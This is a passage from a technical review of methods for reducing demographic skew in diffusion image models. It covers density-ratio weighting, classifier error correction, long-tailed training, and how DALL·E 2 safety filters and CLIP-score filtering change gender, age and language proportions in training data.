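At 80% women with 500 reference images, the correction improves FID by only 0.19. To judge whether that is a lot, it helps to estimate how much of the unweighted model's FID comes from the gender imbalance. The part of FID that compares average features grows with the square of the distance from an even split. This distance is 30 points for the 80% dataset and 40 for the 90% dataset, so the imbalance should cost the two unweighted models FID in the ratio 9 to 16. (Mixing in reference images shrinks both distances by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged.)

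With 500 reference images, the two unweighted models differ by 1.30, which implies that the imbalance worsens the score by about 1.7 in the 80% case and 3.0 in the 90% case. Noise-dependent weighting recovered 0.19 and 0.53, or 11% and 18% of that loss. With 5,000 reference images, the same calculation gives 35% and 46%.

These estimates are rough because they ignore the rest of the FID formula. They also do not show how far the proportions moved. A model could have corrected half of the imbalance and lost most of the FID benefit through slightly worse images, or it could have barely changed the proportions. The results table for FFHQ contains no group shares, so we cannot tell which happened. Kim and colleagues do show pairs of faces generated from the same random starting noise, in which a woman from the unweighted model becomes a man after the correction. These pairs show that the correction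 changes the gender of some faces, but not how many.

### Group shares on CelebA

The researchers tabulate each group's share only for the CelebA dataset. They used a classifier to sort the generated faces into four groups, each with a target of 25%. The last column shows the percentage of faces that would have to change group to make the four groups equal in size.

| | Women, not black hair | Men, not black hair | Women, black hair | Men, black hair | FID | Distance from balance |
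|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed dataset | 46.5% | 29.6% | 11.5% | 12.4% | – | 26.1 |
| All data, unweighted | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 3.55 | 22.8 |
| Fixed weights | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 2.43 | 14.3 |
| Noise-dependent weights | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 2.40 | 8.8 |
| Reference only | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 2.82 | 7.8 |

Noise-dependent weighting removed about 61% of the unweighted model's imbalance, compared with 37% for fixed weighting, but the largest group is still about one and a half times the size of the smallest.

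The two weighting methods have nearly identical FID scores, 2.40 and 2.43, although the one that needs more computation produces noticeably better proportions. A developer who looked only at FID would have little reason to use the extra computation.

The reference-only model is slightly closer to balance, as expected, since it was not trained on the skewed data. Its worse FID probably reflects less varied or less realistic faces. Still, with 8,140 reference images, discarding the other 162,770 is a serious alternative, and on this measure it does better than training on them without weights.

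Summing the groups by gender and by hair colour shows that most of the remaining skew is in hair colour. Women make up 55.8% of the faces from the unweighted model, 51.7% with fixed weights and 51.1% with noise-dependent weights, so both methods nearly correct the gender skew. The share of faces with black hair rises from 27.2% without weights to 35.7% with fixed weights and 41.2% with noise-dependent weights, still short of the 50% target. Almost all of the advantage of noise-dependent weights over fixed weights in this experiment is therefore in hair colour.

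### How much of this could be classifier error?

The reference-only model should have generated black hair about half the time, but the classifier found it in only 42.2% of faces. The random draw of the reference set cannot explain a gap this large. Either the model did not reproduce the proportions of its training data, or the classifier miscounted.

Known error rates make it possible to correct a miscount. If the classifier recognises a fraction a of a group's images and wrongly assigns a fraction f of the other images to the group, the error model of Teo and colleagues implies that the true share p is

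p = (measured share − f) / (a − f)

Generating more images does not remove this error, because the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes on every image. Across four classifiers and two GANs, the estimated shares for gender and black hair were off by 4.98% to 17.13% of the true share. For Stable Diffusion, Teo and colleagues used CLIP to classify about 2,000 faces and found errors of up to 9.14%. Correcting for CLIP's error rates reduced the largest error to 0.05%.

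The same formula applies to CelebA, but Kim and colleagues give no error rates for their classifier, which they trained on the balanced pool. If the unweighted and reference-only models exactly reproduced the 23.9% and 50% black hair in their training data, the measured shares of 27.2% and 42.2% would mean that the classifier misses 29% of people with black hair and wrongly includes 13% of the others. With these error rates, the true share would be about 48% for noise-dependent weighting and 39% for fixed weighting, so the noise-dependent correction would be almost complete.

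That is probably too generous. Such a classifier would be right about 79% of the time on balanced data, while the least accurate one in the study by Teo and colleagues reached 84%. More likely, the classifier miscounts somewhat and the models also deviate from their data. Either way, the ranking of the two weighting methods stays the same, because any classifier better than guessing preserves the order of the shares. The size of the remaining imbalance is much less certain.

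The sampler can also affect the proportions. Zhang and colleagues found that a sampler with random steps shifted the attributes further from the data than DDIM, a widely used deterministic sampler, for the same kind of diffusion model on CelebA. Kim and colleagues used one deterministic sampler throughout, which makes the comparison between methods fair, but another sampler might give somewhat different proportions.

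### Which parts of the method matter

Kim and colleagues tested the weight and the score correction separately on CIFAR-10. With 500 reference images, FID was 12.99 with neither, 13.27 with only the weight, 11.62 with only the score correction and 11.51 with both.

This agrees with the theory, in which only the score correction removes the skew. Adding the weight to the correction changed FID by at most 0.16 at every reference size, and with 2,500 reference images the correction alone was slightly better (5.43 against 5.59). A developer could probably leave out the weight with very little loss.

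The researchers also varied the exponent α, which sets the strength of the correction, on both CIFAR datasets with 500 reference images. As α rose from 0 (no correction) to 1 (the standard method), both FID and the class proportions improved, whereas with fixed weights, improving one worsened the other. For any given amount of remaining skew, noise-dependent weighting had a much better FID. Raising α further, to as high as 2.5, did not improve on the standard method's FID of 11.51 on CIFAR-10.

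In this sweep, the measure of skew compares the generated images with the reference set, not with exactly equal shares. A random set of 500 images has about 50 per CIFAR-10 class, give or take seven. Some of the measured agreement could therefore come from reproducing chance imbalances in the reference set.

Another experiment stopped the discriminator's training early. When training stopped after very few steps, the discriminator's signals were wrong, and the resulting diffusion model was worse than one with no correction. Stopping after 1,500 steps gave an FID of 11.52, almost the same as the 11.51 after the full 10,000. By 1,500 steps the discriminator had trained on each of the 500 reference images about 190 times, yet the remaining 8,500 steps did no visible damage. This suggests that noise protects the discriminator fairly well from the memorisation that ruins fixed weights, at least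 on small pictures of objects.

### Correcting during training or during sampling

Kim and colleagues also tried adding the discriminator's gradient during sampling instead of training, again on CIFAR-10 with 500 reference images. The FID was 12.55 at the standard strength and 12.15 at the best strength they found, which was better than with no correction but worse than the 11.51 from correcting the training target. Sampling also took nearly three times as long.

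In theory, both approaches lead to the same score, so the gap must come from imperfect networks. The result fits the idea that training smooths out some errors in the discriminator's gradient, but the experiment does not test this.

In their results table, Kim and colleagues call the sampling method "Fair-Diffusion", after a published method that changes how a text-to-image model responds to prompts. They tested their own adaptation, which uses a reference set and no text, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the published method would perform against weighting.

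### Text-to-image models

The experiments so far use models without prompts. Kim and colleagues also report one small demonstration on a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion. In the samples they show, the model generated only women for the prompt "nurse". They collected about 50 reference images and fine-tuned the model with noise-dependent weighting, using a technique designed to teach a model a new subject from a few pictures. The tuned model could generate male nurses.

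This is weak evidence because the researchers show samples but do not count how many nurses are men, and they report no measure of image quality. They also do not compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 50 images, which might have produced male nurses as well. They suggest building a reference set for each combination of prompt and skew that society considers important, and using these sets when training a model from scratch. A separate test that used images from Stable Diffusion as extra reference data went badly.

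A more systematic test comes from a competing method. Hou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InvDiff*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three skewed datasets and used noise-dependent weighting as a baseline for their own approach, which can work without a reference set. Waterbirds contains birds whose usual background is land or water, and FairFace contains faces labelled by race and gender. The researchers measured skew as the average difference between the shares of each pair of groups, so 0 is perfectly even and 0.80 for two groups means a 90/10 split. The arrows show the change from the ordinary fine-tuned model to the one with noise-dependent weighting:

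| Dataset | Skew | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.89 → 0.87 | 78.13 → 156.90 | 0.16 → 0.00 |
| CelebA | 0.80 → 0.49 | 70.52 → 91.63 | 0.49 → 0.02 |
| FairFace | 0.41 → 0.36 | 115.90 → 67.31 | 0.31 → 0.18 |

These FID values use features from a different network, so they cannot be compared with the earlier ones. The drop in recall is more worrying. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the corrected model lost almost all of its variety, the failure that noise-dependent weighting avoided on CIFAR-10.

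The FairFace results also show that ranking methods by FID can be misleading. Noise-dependent weighting had by far the best FID of all the methods tested, but it hardly changed the racial proportions. A version of InvDiff that uses group labels reduced the skew to 0.11, but its FID was worse, at 120.39.

The test also has problems. According to the paper, the CelebA prompts asked for a celebrity with or without blond hair, and the classifier also judged hair colour. If so, a model that followed its prompts perfectly would get the worst possible score. The description may be wrong, but the fall from 0.80 to 0.49 is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is. The FairFace shares come from only 123 images per prompt, so a change of 0.05 is not much larger than the sampling error.

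Researchers often tune competing methods less carefully than their own, and a recall near zero may mean that this baseline was badly set up. Stable Diffusion also works on compressed versions of images, so a discriminator designed for ordinary pixels may need changes. These results are the only systematic measurements available, and they are mostly discouraging, although they do not prove that the method fails at this scale.

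As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the original CIFAR, FFHQ and CelebA experiments, or to have trained a large text-to-image model from scratch with noise-dependent weighting. Some newer research leaves the training data unchanged and intervenes during sampling. In *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance*, Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh (2026) call it intractable to correct massive training sets by hand, and adjust the score instead. Their comparison of debiasing methods does not include noise-dependent weighting. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) takes the same general approach on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1.

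Theory has moved on somewhat further. Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, study a model that learns from one distribution but has to match a slightly different, unknown one. They prove that even the best possible method has an extra error in the score proportional to

ε² / t₀

where ε is the largest possible distance between the two distributions and t₀ is the lowest noise level considered. More training data from the original distribution cannot remove this error. It grows as t₀ approaches zero, because noise smooths out the differences between distributions and there is less smoothing near the clean image. Kim and colleagues likewise found their density ratios least accurate at low noise. But the theorem assumes that the developer knows nothing about the direction of the shift, which is exactly the information that a reference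 set provides.

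## Weighting by group labels when minority images are scarce

Many of the failures in the last three sections came from badly estimated density ratios. If every training image has a group label, the developer can calculate the weights instead of estimating them. The weight for an image in group g is q(g)/p(g), the group's target share divided by its share of the training data. Errors in the labels carry over into the weights.

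With several attributes, each combination needs its own weight. In the four-group dataset of Choi and colleagues, women and men are equally common, but only 14.8% of the faces have black hair. Weighting for hair colour alone would raise that share to 50%, but women with black hair would make up 21% of the weighted total and men with black hair 29%. The share of women would also fall from 50% to 47%. Weighting by combination avoids this, but some combinations will contain very few images.

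### Weighting, oversampling and undersampling

In this example, a dataset has 40,000 faces, 36,000 from group A and 4,000 from group B, and the target is a 50/50 split. The table shows the results of 40,000 draws. The last column uses the variance formula of An and colleagues and assumes that gradients vary equally in both groups.

| Method | Appearances per image (A, B) | Weight per appearance (A, B) | Distinct images available | Relative gradient variance |
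|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | 1, 1 | 0.556, 5 | 40,000 | 2.78 |
| Oversampling B | 0.556, 5 | 1, 1 | 40,000 | 1 |
| Undersampling A | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 8,000 | 1 |

Loss weighting needs a batch of about 356 images to produce gradients as steady as oversampling produces with 128. The difference is far larger at a 99/1 split, where 28% of randomly drawn batches of 128 contain no images from group B and each image from B has a weight of 50.

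Repeating images is also less wasteful in diffusion training than elsewhere, because each appearance gets new noise and a new noise level. Oversampling trains the network on five different noised versions of each face from B, whereas loss weighting trains it on one version and multiplies its loss by five. Since both have the same expected loss, oversampling is usually the better choice. Undersampling is just as steady but discards 32,000 usable faces.

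### Equal counts, unequal quality

Suppose a network memorises its training set and generates only copies. If the weights are correct, half of its output comes from the 4,000 photographs of group B. Among about 75 generated faces from group B, there is an even chance that two copy the same photograph. Reaching the same chance for group A takes about 220 faces. The group shares are correct, but group B is much less varied. Real models do not copy everything, but heavier weights on the smaller group make them more likely to copy its photographs.

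In *Improving Diffusion Models for Class-Imbalanced Training Data via Capacity Manipulation*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on celebrity faces with 100 women for every man and measured image quality separately for each gender. The model's FID was 7.1 for women and 16.4 for men.

Some of that gap could exist because men's faces are harder to generate or because the photographs of men vary more. In *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025) separated scarcity from difficulty by training one model on a long-tailed version of TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes, and another on the original balanced version. For the rarest third of the classes, which hold about 3% of the long-tailed images, FID was 40.1 with long-tailed data and 25.6 with balanced data, so scarcity worsened it by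 14.5 points.

Most research on long-tailed data, including both of these papers, uses *class-conditional* models, which receive the label as an input. The user chooses the class when generating, so class proportions are no longer a problem and only image quality remains a concern. In these models, a class weight doesn't change the best prediction for its class, because all images in the class have the same weight. The weight matters only because the classes share one network of limited size and because training usually hides the label some of the time to make guidance possible.

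Balanced sampling thus has less to gain in a conditional model, but it still repeats the rare images. Its results are mixed. Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models*, tested it on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the commonest class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. The table adds results from Hong and colleagues at the same ratio and from Chen and colleagues:

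| Dataset | Experiment | FID, ordinary sampling | FID, balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Qin and colleagues | 7.38 | 10.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hong and colleagues | 10.16 | 11.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hong and colleagues | 10.70 | 12.33 |
| TinyImageNet | Chen and colleagues | 18.7 | 17.2 |

Recall fell slightly in all three CIFAR experiments, which is consistent with the network generating more repetitive images. The rarest CIFAR-100 class has only five images, and balanced sampling shows each of them 100 times as often as an image from the most common class. On TinyImageNet, balanced sampling recovered 6.5 of the 14.5 points lost to scarcity, even though Chen and colleagues warn that it worsens overfitting.

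Qin and colleagues report more direct signs of memorisation. For one rare class, an ordinary model generated only images very similar to the training data. With strong guidance, its images of a moderately rare class almost exactly matched a training picture. These observations cover only a few classes and don't include a count of copies. The CIFAR results probably exaggerate the danger for a 90/10 dataset with 4,000 minority faces, which is a much milder case. They are more relevant to combinations of attributes with few images.

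### Borrowing from the larger group

A network could learn about lighting, pose and the general layout of a face in photographs of men from photographs of women. Several methods therefore try to share this information between classes instead of giving the rare images more weight.

Qin and colleagues add a term that pulls the predictions for different classes together. Leaving out a technical detail, their loss is

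‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖² + τt · ‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε_θ(x_t, y′)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise, y is the image's class and y′ is a randomly drawn class. They set τ to 0.001, so τt rises from almost 0 to 1 over the 1,000 noise levels. The classes share most at high noise, where only the rough layout is visible. (The detail is that they split the second term in two and let each part train only one of the predictions. Otherwise the network could learn to ignore the class.) FID on the long-tailed CIFAR-100 fell from 7.38 to 6.26, and recall rose from 0.52 to 0.57. It also fell on the balanced CIFAR-100, from 3.11 to 2.72, so part of the benefit has nothing to do with imbalance.

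*Long-Tailed Diffusion Models with Oriented Calibration* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best prediction under this loss is a mixture of the ordinary target and the average prediction for the other classes. The other classes contribute half of the mixture at the highest noise level and about 9% at level 100. In this formula, their share does not shrink when the rare class has plenty of images.

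Their own method borrows from actual images instead of the network's predictions:

1. Draw a batch with equal numbers from each class, and add noise to each image.
2. For each noised image, pick a clean image from the batch at random, favouring those most likely to have produced it.
3. If the picked image belongs to a class at least as common as the original one, train the network to denoise towards the picked image, but keep the original label. Otherwise, use the ordinary target.

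At high noise, a picture labelled as a man may teach the network to move towards a photograph of a woman. Below about noise level 500, the image picked as the target is nearly always the original, so the details still come from men. FID on long-tailed CIFAR-10 fell from 10.72 to 6.89, compared with 7.27 for the method of Qin and colleagues. In models without labels, it worked better to move noised images from common classes towards rare ones. This makes sense because such models also have to get the proportions right.

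Hong and colleagues instead reserve part of the network for the minority. They had found that removing the smallest 10% of a model's parameters hurt rare classes most, which suggests that common classes take up most of the network. Their method splits each parameter matrix W into two parts:

W = W_g + BA

W_g holds general knowledge, and BA, a product of two thin matrices, is for the minority. An extra loss compares the full network's prediction with the prediction from W_g alone:

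(ω_con − ω_div) · ‖ε_full − ε_general‖²

The factor ω_con is proportional to the size of the image's class, and ω_div is inversely proportional to it. With 100 women for every man, ω_con − ω_div is about +1.96 for women and −1.96 for men. Training therefore makes the two predictions agree for women and differ for men, which forces knowledge specific to men into BA. The two parts are merged after training, so generation requires no extra computation.

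They compared all three methods on the celebrity faces:

| Method | FID, women (100:1) | FID, men (100:1) | FID, men (50:1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.14 | 16.43 | 14.81 |
| Pulling predictions together (Qin and colleagues) | 7.04 | 14.27 | 12.59 |
| Borrowing images (Zhang and colleagues) | 7.09 | 13.96 | 12.94 |
| Reserved parameters (Hong and colleagues) | 6.82 | 12.79 | 11.27 |

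Every method improves results for men without worsening them for women, but even the best closes only about a third of the gap between the two at 100:1. Doubling the number of men relative to women, with ordinary training, improves men's FID by 1.6 points, while reserved parameters improve it by 3.6.

Chen and colleagues combine two additional losses. The first pulls the prediction with a label towards the prediction without one:

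(t/T) · ‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε_θ(x_t)‖²

The second is a *contrastive* loss, which pushes the network's internal descriptions of different images apart:

−log { e^(1/κ) / [ e^(1/κ) + Σ_j e^(h_i · h_j / κ) ] }

Here h_i is the description of image i, computed without its label and scaled to length 1. The sum runs over the other images in the batch, and κ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss is highest when all the descriptions are identical. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the method lowered FID for the rarest classes from 33.9 to 22.5. The extra losses slow training, but the method reached an FID of 24.5 in the time that ordinary training took to reach 33.9. Overall recall fell from 18.6% to 17.3%, although the method is meant to increase variety, so much of the better FID may come from more realistic images.

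For text-to-image models, *PoGDiff* (2025) encourages the network to generate the same image for similar prompts, so that what it learns from common prompts can carry over to rare ones.

Sharing does not always work. In all four of Hong and colleagues' tests with 1,000 or more classes, the method of Qin and colleagues gave worse FID than ordinary training. *Decision Boundary-aware Generation for Long-tailed Learning* (2026) describes how transfer from common to rare classes can also make the classes overlap and cause the images within a class to drift. For demographic groups, this could make minority faces look like majority faces with a few features changed.

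*FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical images, notes that psoriasis often looks greyish or violet on dark skin rather than salmon pink, so a model that borrows its appearance from light skin would learn the wrong colours. In the paper's skin dataset, the two darkest of six skin types make up less than 13% of the images. The method combines oversampling of rare pairs of group and disease with a diversity loss and feedback based on physicians' preferences. It reduced the variance of FID across skin-image subgroups from 862.2 to 317.3. The standard deviation fell from about 29 points to 18, so quality still differs a great deal between groups. In the samples shown, methods based on resampling alone sometimes failed badly, and one produced something like an ear instead of a skin lesion.

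### Weights from a worst case

Counts are not the only possible basis for class weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning then Reweighting*, choose weights by a contest between the network, which minimises its loss, and the weights, which try to make that loss as large as possible:

min over θ, max over a: Σ a_i · [ ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_i(θ_ref) ]

Here a_i is the weight of class i, and the weights are positive and sum to 1. The loss on class i is ℓ_i, and θ_ref is a reference model already trained on the full dataset. Negative differences count as zero. A class gains weight when the reference model has a low loss on it and the new model does not yet. The average weights from this first run are then used as fixed class weights to train the final model.

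The purpose of the weighting was to train on less data, and CIFAR-10 already has classes of equal size. The weights improved FID from 7.39 to 6.71 with 10% of CIFAR-10, and from 18.49 to 13.94 with 20% of ImageNet.

Li and colleagues found that the method gave above-average weights to classes that were easy to generate, rather than to the weakest groups. A class that is hard for both models has little excess loss. The method also needs a reference model trained on plenty of images from every class, which a developer with few minority images lacks. In a model without labels, the weights would also change the proportions of classes in the output. If ten classes are equally common and one of them gets a weight of 0.15, it will make up 15% of the generated images.

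Weights based on loss can also fail to favour rare classes. Hong and colleagues found similar training loss for common and rare CIFAR-100 classes, although image quality was very different. A network that has memorised five pictures can denoise them well. This may be why focal loss, which gives more weight to examples with large errors, did not improve FID in their experiments. On CIFAR-100, FID changed from 10.16 to 10.21.

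### Do weights still matter after long training?

A well-known objection to importance weighting comes from research on classifiers. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights gradually lose their effect as a large network trains. Once the network gets every training label right with high confidence, every example's loss is close to zero, so multiplying it by five changes little.

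Even in classifiers, the effect of weighting does not always disappear. In *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on long-tailed CIFAR-100 for 200 passes through the data. Weights inversely proportional to class size raised accuracy from 45.5% to 47.7% at an imbalance ratio of 50:1, but lowered it from 36.8% to 25.3% at 200:1. Rangwani (2024), in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, found that heavy weights can leave the rare classes at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but could still fall in some directions, which may explain the drop.

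The objection is weaker for diffusion models without labels, because they can only predict an average over possible clean images, so their training loss cannot reach zero. The exact answer for a finite dataset follows from the denoising loss. If image x_i has weight w_i, the best possible score at x_t is

Σ r_i · (√α_t · x_i − x_t) / (1 − α_t)

with r_i proportional to w_i · exp( −‖x_t − √α_t · x_i‖² / [2(1 − α_t)] )

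where the r_i add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues start from the unweighted version of this formula. It is the score of a mixture with one Gaussian around each training image, in which w_i sets the size of each Gaussian's share. A sampler that followed it exactly would end at image i with probability w_i / Σw. With correct group weights, even a model that has completely memorised its data should therefore have the right proportions.

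The formula also shows that the weights matter mostly at high noise. At low noise, one training image is so much closer than the others that its r_i is almost 1 whatever its weight, much as in a classifier. At high noise, no single image is so much closer, so the weights have a large effect on each r_i. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues give an idea of where the change happens. Within a batch of CIFAR-10 images, the chance that the picked image differs from the original rises from about 0 at level 500 to almost 1 at level 800.

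This derivation assumes a perfect network, and the experimental evidence is indirect. Kim and colleagues' fixed weights clearly changed the group shares on CelebA, but those weights were estimated, and the researchers kept each model's checkpoint with the best FID instead of training as long as possible. Zhang and colleagues trained models without labels for 500,000 steps on long-tailed CIFAR-10. The ordinary model got worse as it overfitted, while their corrected model remained stable. But their correction changes the training targets as well as the sampling, and FID does not measure class shares. A direct test would use correct group weights to train a model without labels far past overfitting, and count the groups in its generated images at regular intervals.

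### Losses that discount large errors

Some training methods reduce the influence of examples with large errors, on the assumption that such examples are often corrupted. *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising* (Li and Dong, 2026) multiplies each example's gradient by a factor that shrinks as the error grows. In one version, the factor is e^(−m/4), where m is the squared error scaled according to the noise level. With 30% of CIFAR-10 contaminated, a version that discounts large errors more strongly improved FID from 93.0 to 77.5.

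A robust loss could also discount minority images. Average training losses seem to be similar across classes, but the average hides differences at the noise levels that determine the proportions. When an indistinct image comes from group A nine times in ten, the ordinary prediction leans towards A, so the error is small for images from A and large for images from B. The robust loss treats the images from B as outliers and moves the prediction further towards A.

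The size of the effect depends on how different the two directions are. Suppose predicting A's direction when the image came from B gives m = 4, and ignore all other sources of error. With the factor e^(−m/4), the best prediction gives B's direction a coefficient of about 0.04 instead of 0.10. If m is 1, the coefficient is 0.08, and for much smaller errors the robust loss is nearly the same as the ordinary one. These figures are calculated, not measured, but they suggest that a developer who uses a robust loss on skewed data should count the groups in the output with and without it. Correct group weights would not fully prevent the problem. They would make A and B equally important at this image, but wherever one group is still more likely, the loss would continue to favour it.

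## Filtering and rebalancing web-scale image-text data

Before training starts, developers of large text-to-image models filter out images that are explicit, poorly captioned or nearly identical to others. This removes far more images than a robust loss discounts during training. These filters can change the mix of genders and races in the data, even though nobody designs them to select people by either.

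### Safety filters and DALL·E 2

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2022 with DALL·E 2, which it trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. To stop the model from generating violent or sexual images, OpenAI trained classifiers to find such images in the data and removed them. It set the classifiers to err on the side of removing too much, since training a model on new material later is easier than undoing what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

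To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The model trained on filtered data generated less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, while the filtered model generated almost only men.

OpenAI suspected that the dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may be biased. Either would make the filters remove more images of women than of men. To check whether this had happened, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%.

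This difference is too small to explain the result for the prompt "a ceo". Suppose the unfiltered model generated 75% men for this prompt. If the filters removed 14% of the female chief executives and 6% of the male ones, the share of men would rise only to 76.6%. Guidance would not add much either, because under the formula for guided proportions given earlier, a shift that is the same with and without the prompt changes the ratio of men to women by 9% at every guidance scale. Perhaps the filters removed far more women from images related to this prompt than from the dataset as a whole, or perhaps OpenAI looked at too few images for a reliable estimate. We cannot know, because OpenAI published no counts of generated images.

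### Reweighting towards the unfiltered data

OpenAI corrected the imbalance with the density-ratio method of Choi and colleagues, using the unfiltered dataset as the reference. In OpenAI's example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and the filters remove 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats. Two-thirds of the remaining images then show cats. Multiplying the loss of every dog image by 2 gives cats and dogs equal total weight again.

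OpenAI found such weights without choosing the categories by hand. It trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the two datasets and weighted each image by the predicted odds that it came from the unfiltered data. An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 4. In the cats-and-dogs example, a classifier that recognises only the animal would output a probability of 0.6 for dogs and 0.43 for cats. The odds are 1.5 and 0.75, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

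OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak by using a *linear probe*, a single layer of adjustable weights, on the features of a small CLIP model. The main risk was that a more powerful classifier could learn the exact rule that the filters apply, even with unlimited data, rather than that it would memorise examples.

The density ratio shows why that would be a problem. Every image in the filtered dataset also appears in the unfiltered one. If a share Z of all images survives, each surviving image makes up a larger part of the total, by a factor of 1/Z. The exact ratio is therefore

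p_unfiltered(x) / p_filtered(x) = Z

for every surviving image, cat or dog. In the example, Z is 0.375. A perfect classifier would give all the images this same weight, and the model would still generate twice as many cats as dogs. The mean weight would also be 0.375 instead of 1, the warning sign described earlier, because the removed images all lie where the filtered density is zero.

A weak classifier avoids this because it cannot distinguish the removed dogs from the remaining ones. It detects only that dogs have become rarer, so the remaining dogs get extra weight to make up for the removed ones.

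The weights are highest for images that resemble the removed ones, so they could bring back some of the borderline content that the filters had reduced. For example, if the filters removed four-fifths of the beach photographs, each remaining one would count five times as much as an image from a category that lost nothing. OpenAI does not report whether the weights had this side effect.

### What the repair restored

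OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights. On the biased examples OpenAI had found earlier, the new model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. OpenAI then repeated the word count, multiplying each caption by its image's weight. Of "man" and "woman", one was now 1% rarer than in the unfiltered data and the other was 1% more common, though OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear which was which. Most of the other words it checked also moved closer to their original frequencies.

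This is a reasonable test because the classifier used only images and the count used only captions. But the test measures the weighted training data, so it cannot replace a count of the people in the generated images.

A more basic limit is the method's target. OpenAI used its own unfiltered web data as the reference, so at best the method restores the skew that the data had before filtering. For "a ceo", that still means more men than women. OpenAI acknowledges this and describes the bias in the original data as a difficult problem that it did not try to solve here. The method worked at this scale partly because a developer who wants to undo a filter already has hundreds of millions of reference images. Aiming for proportions different from the web's is harder because the developer has to find a reference set somewhere else.

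### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

For its next model, DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particular kinds, such as graphic sexual images and hateful images (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). OpenAI says this change enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women, but gives no figures.

If an image's content is acceptable, keeping it is better than filtering it out and giving more weight to similar images, because this preserves variety as well as the number of examples.

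The output was still skewed, though no longer towards men. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that the people in the images were mostly white, young and female. The effect of the looser filters is hard to isolate, because users' requests and ChatGPT's rewriting of them also affected who appeared. OpenAI then tuned the rewriting to describe more varied people, which changes the images users get but not the proportions the model has learned.

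### Filtering by image-text similarity

Safety filters removed about 5% of OpenAI's data, but filters for caption quality often remove most of a dataset, because many web captions have little to do with their images. A common method compares the CLIP embeddings of each image and its caption, and drops pairs whose similarity falls below a threshold. LAION-400M was filtered this way, so the counts of men, women and racial groups given earlier for that dataset describe only the people in pairs that passed the filter.

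Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured what filtering by CLIP score removes. They took 12.8 million image-text pairs from the pool of DataComp, a benchmark for building training datasets, and kept the 30% with the highest scores, as DataComp's creators had done. They then ran Amazon's face-analysis service on 100,000 random images from the pool, and it found exactly one face in about 11,000 of them.

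The service labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more after, so the share labelled female fell from 41.3% to 37.9%. The *pass rate*, the percentage of pairs that pass the filter, was 3.8 percentage points higher for men, which implies rates of roughly 29% for men and 25% for women.

Because commercial classifiers make mistakes, the researchers also compared the faces with a database of portraits whose subjects had stated their own gender and race. By this method, 27.6% of men and 24.9% of women passed. Men again passed at a higher rate, but the gap is smaller and only a little over twice its standard error.

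It was wider among older people:

| Apparent age | Women in the sample | Pass rate, women | Men in the sample | Pass rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 348 | 20% | 799 | 28% |
| 50–59 | 243 | 24% | 737 | 28% |
| 60–69 | 54 | 22% | 290 | 28% |

In 100,000 random web images, only 54 showed a single face that looked like a woman in her sixties, and about 12 of these passed the filter. The pass rate for such a small group is uncertain, but these images are scarce enough to make weights ineffective. Among children and teenagers, girls were more common than boys, and their images passed the filter slightly more often.

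Hong, Agnew and colleagues use the term *exclusion amplification* for this pattern, in which groups that are already rare lose a larger share of their images. Their results for race fit the pattern less well. White people made up 66.8% of the faces in the portrait comparison, but Black and Latino people had higher pass rates than White people, and only Asian people had a lower one. The comparison also relied on CLIP features, so its errors may be related to the filter's.

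The filter also changes how often some words appear with each gender. Captions with "career" or "technology" passed more often if they mentioned men, as did those with "queen" or "girl" if they mentioned women. For the most extreme words, the difference was 10 to 20 percentage points. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" had some of the lowest pass rates, but so did captions with "Christian". One likely reason is that a photograph rarely shows a person's sexuality or religion, so CLIP detects little in the image that matches the word.

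Language made an even larger difference. English captions made up 35.5% of the pool and had a pass rate of 48%, so filtering raised their share to about 57%. CLIP was trained on English captions and gives low scores to good captions in other languages, which probably explains much of the geographical skew. Among countries that host many of the websites, India had the highest pass rate, at 43%, and Japan the lowest, at 10%. The gap between Western and other countries shrank when the researchers looked only at English text.

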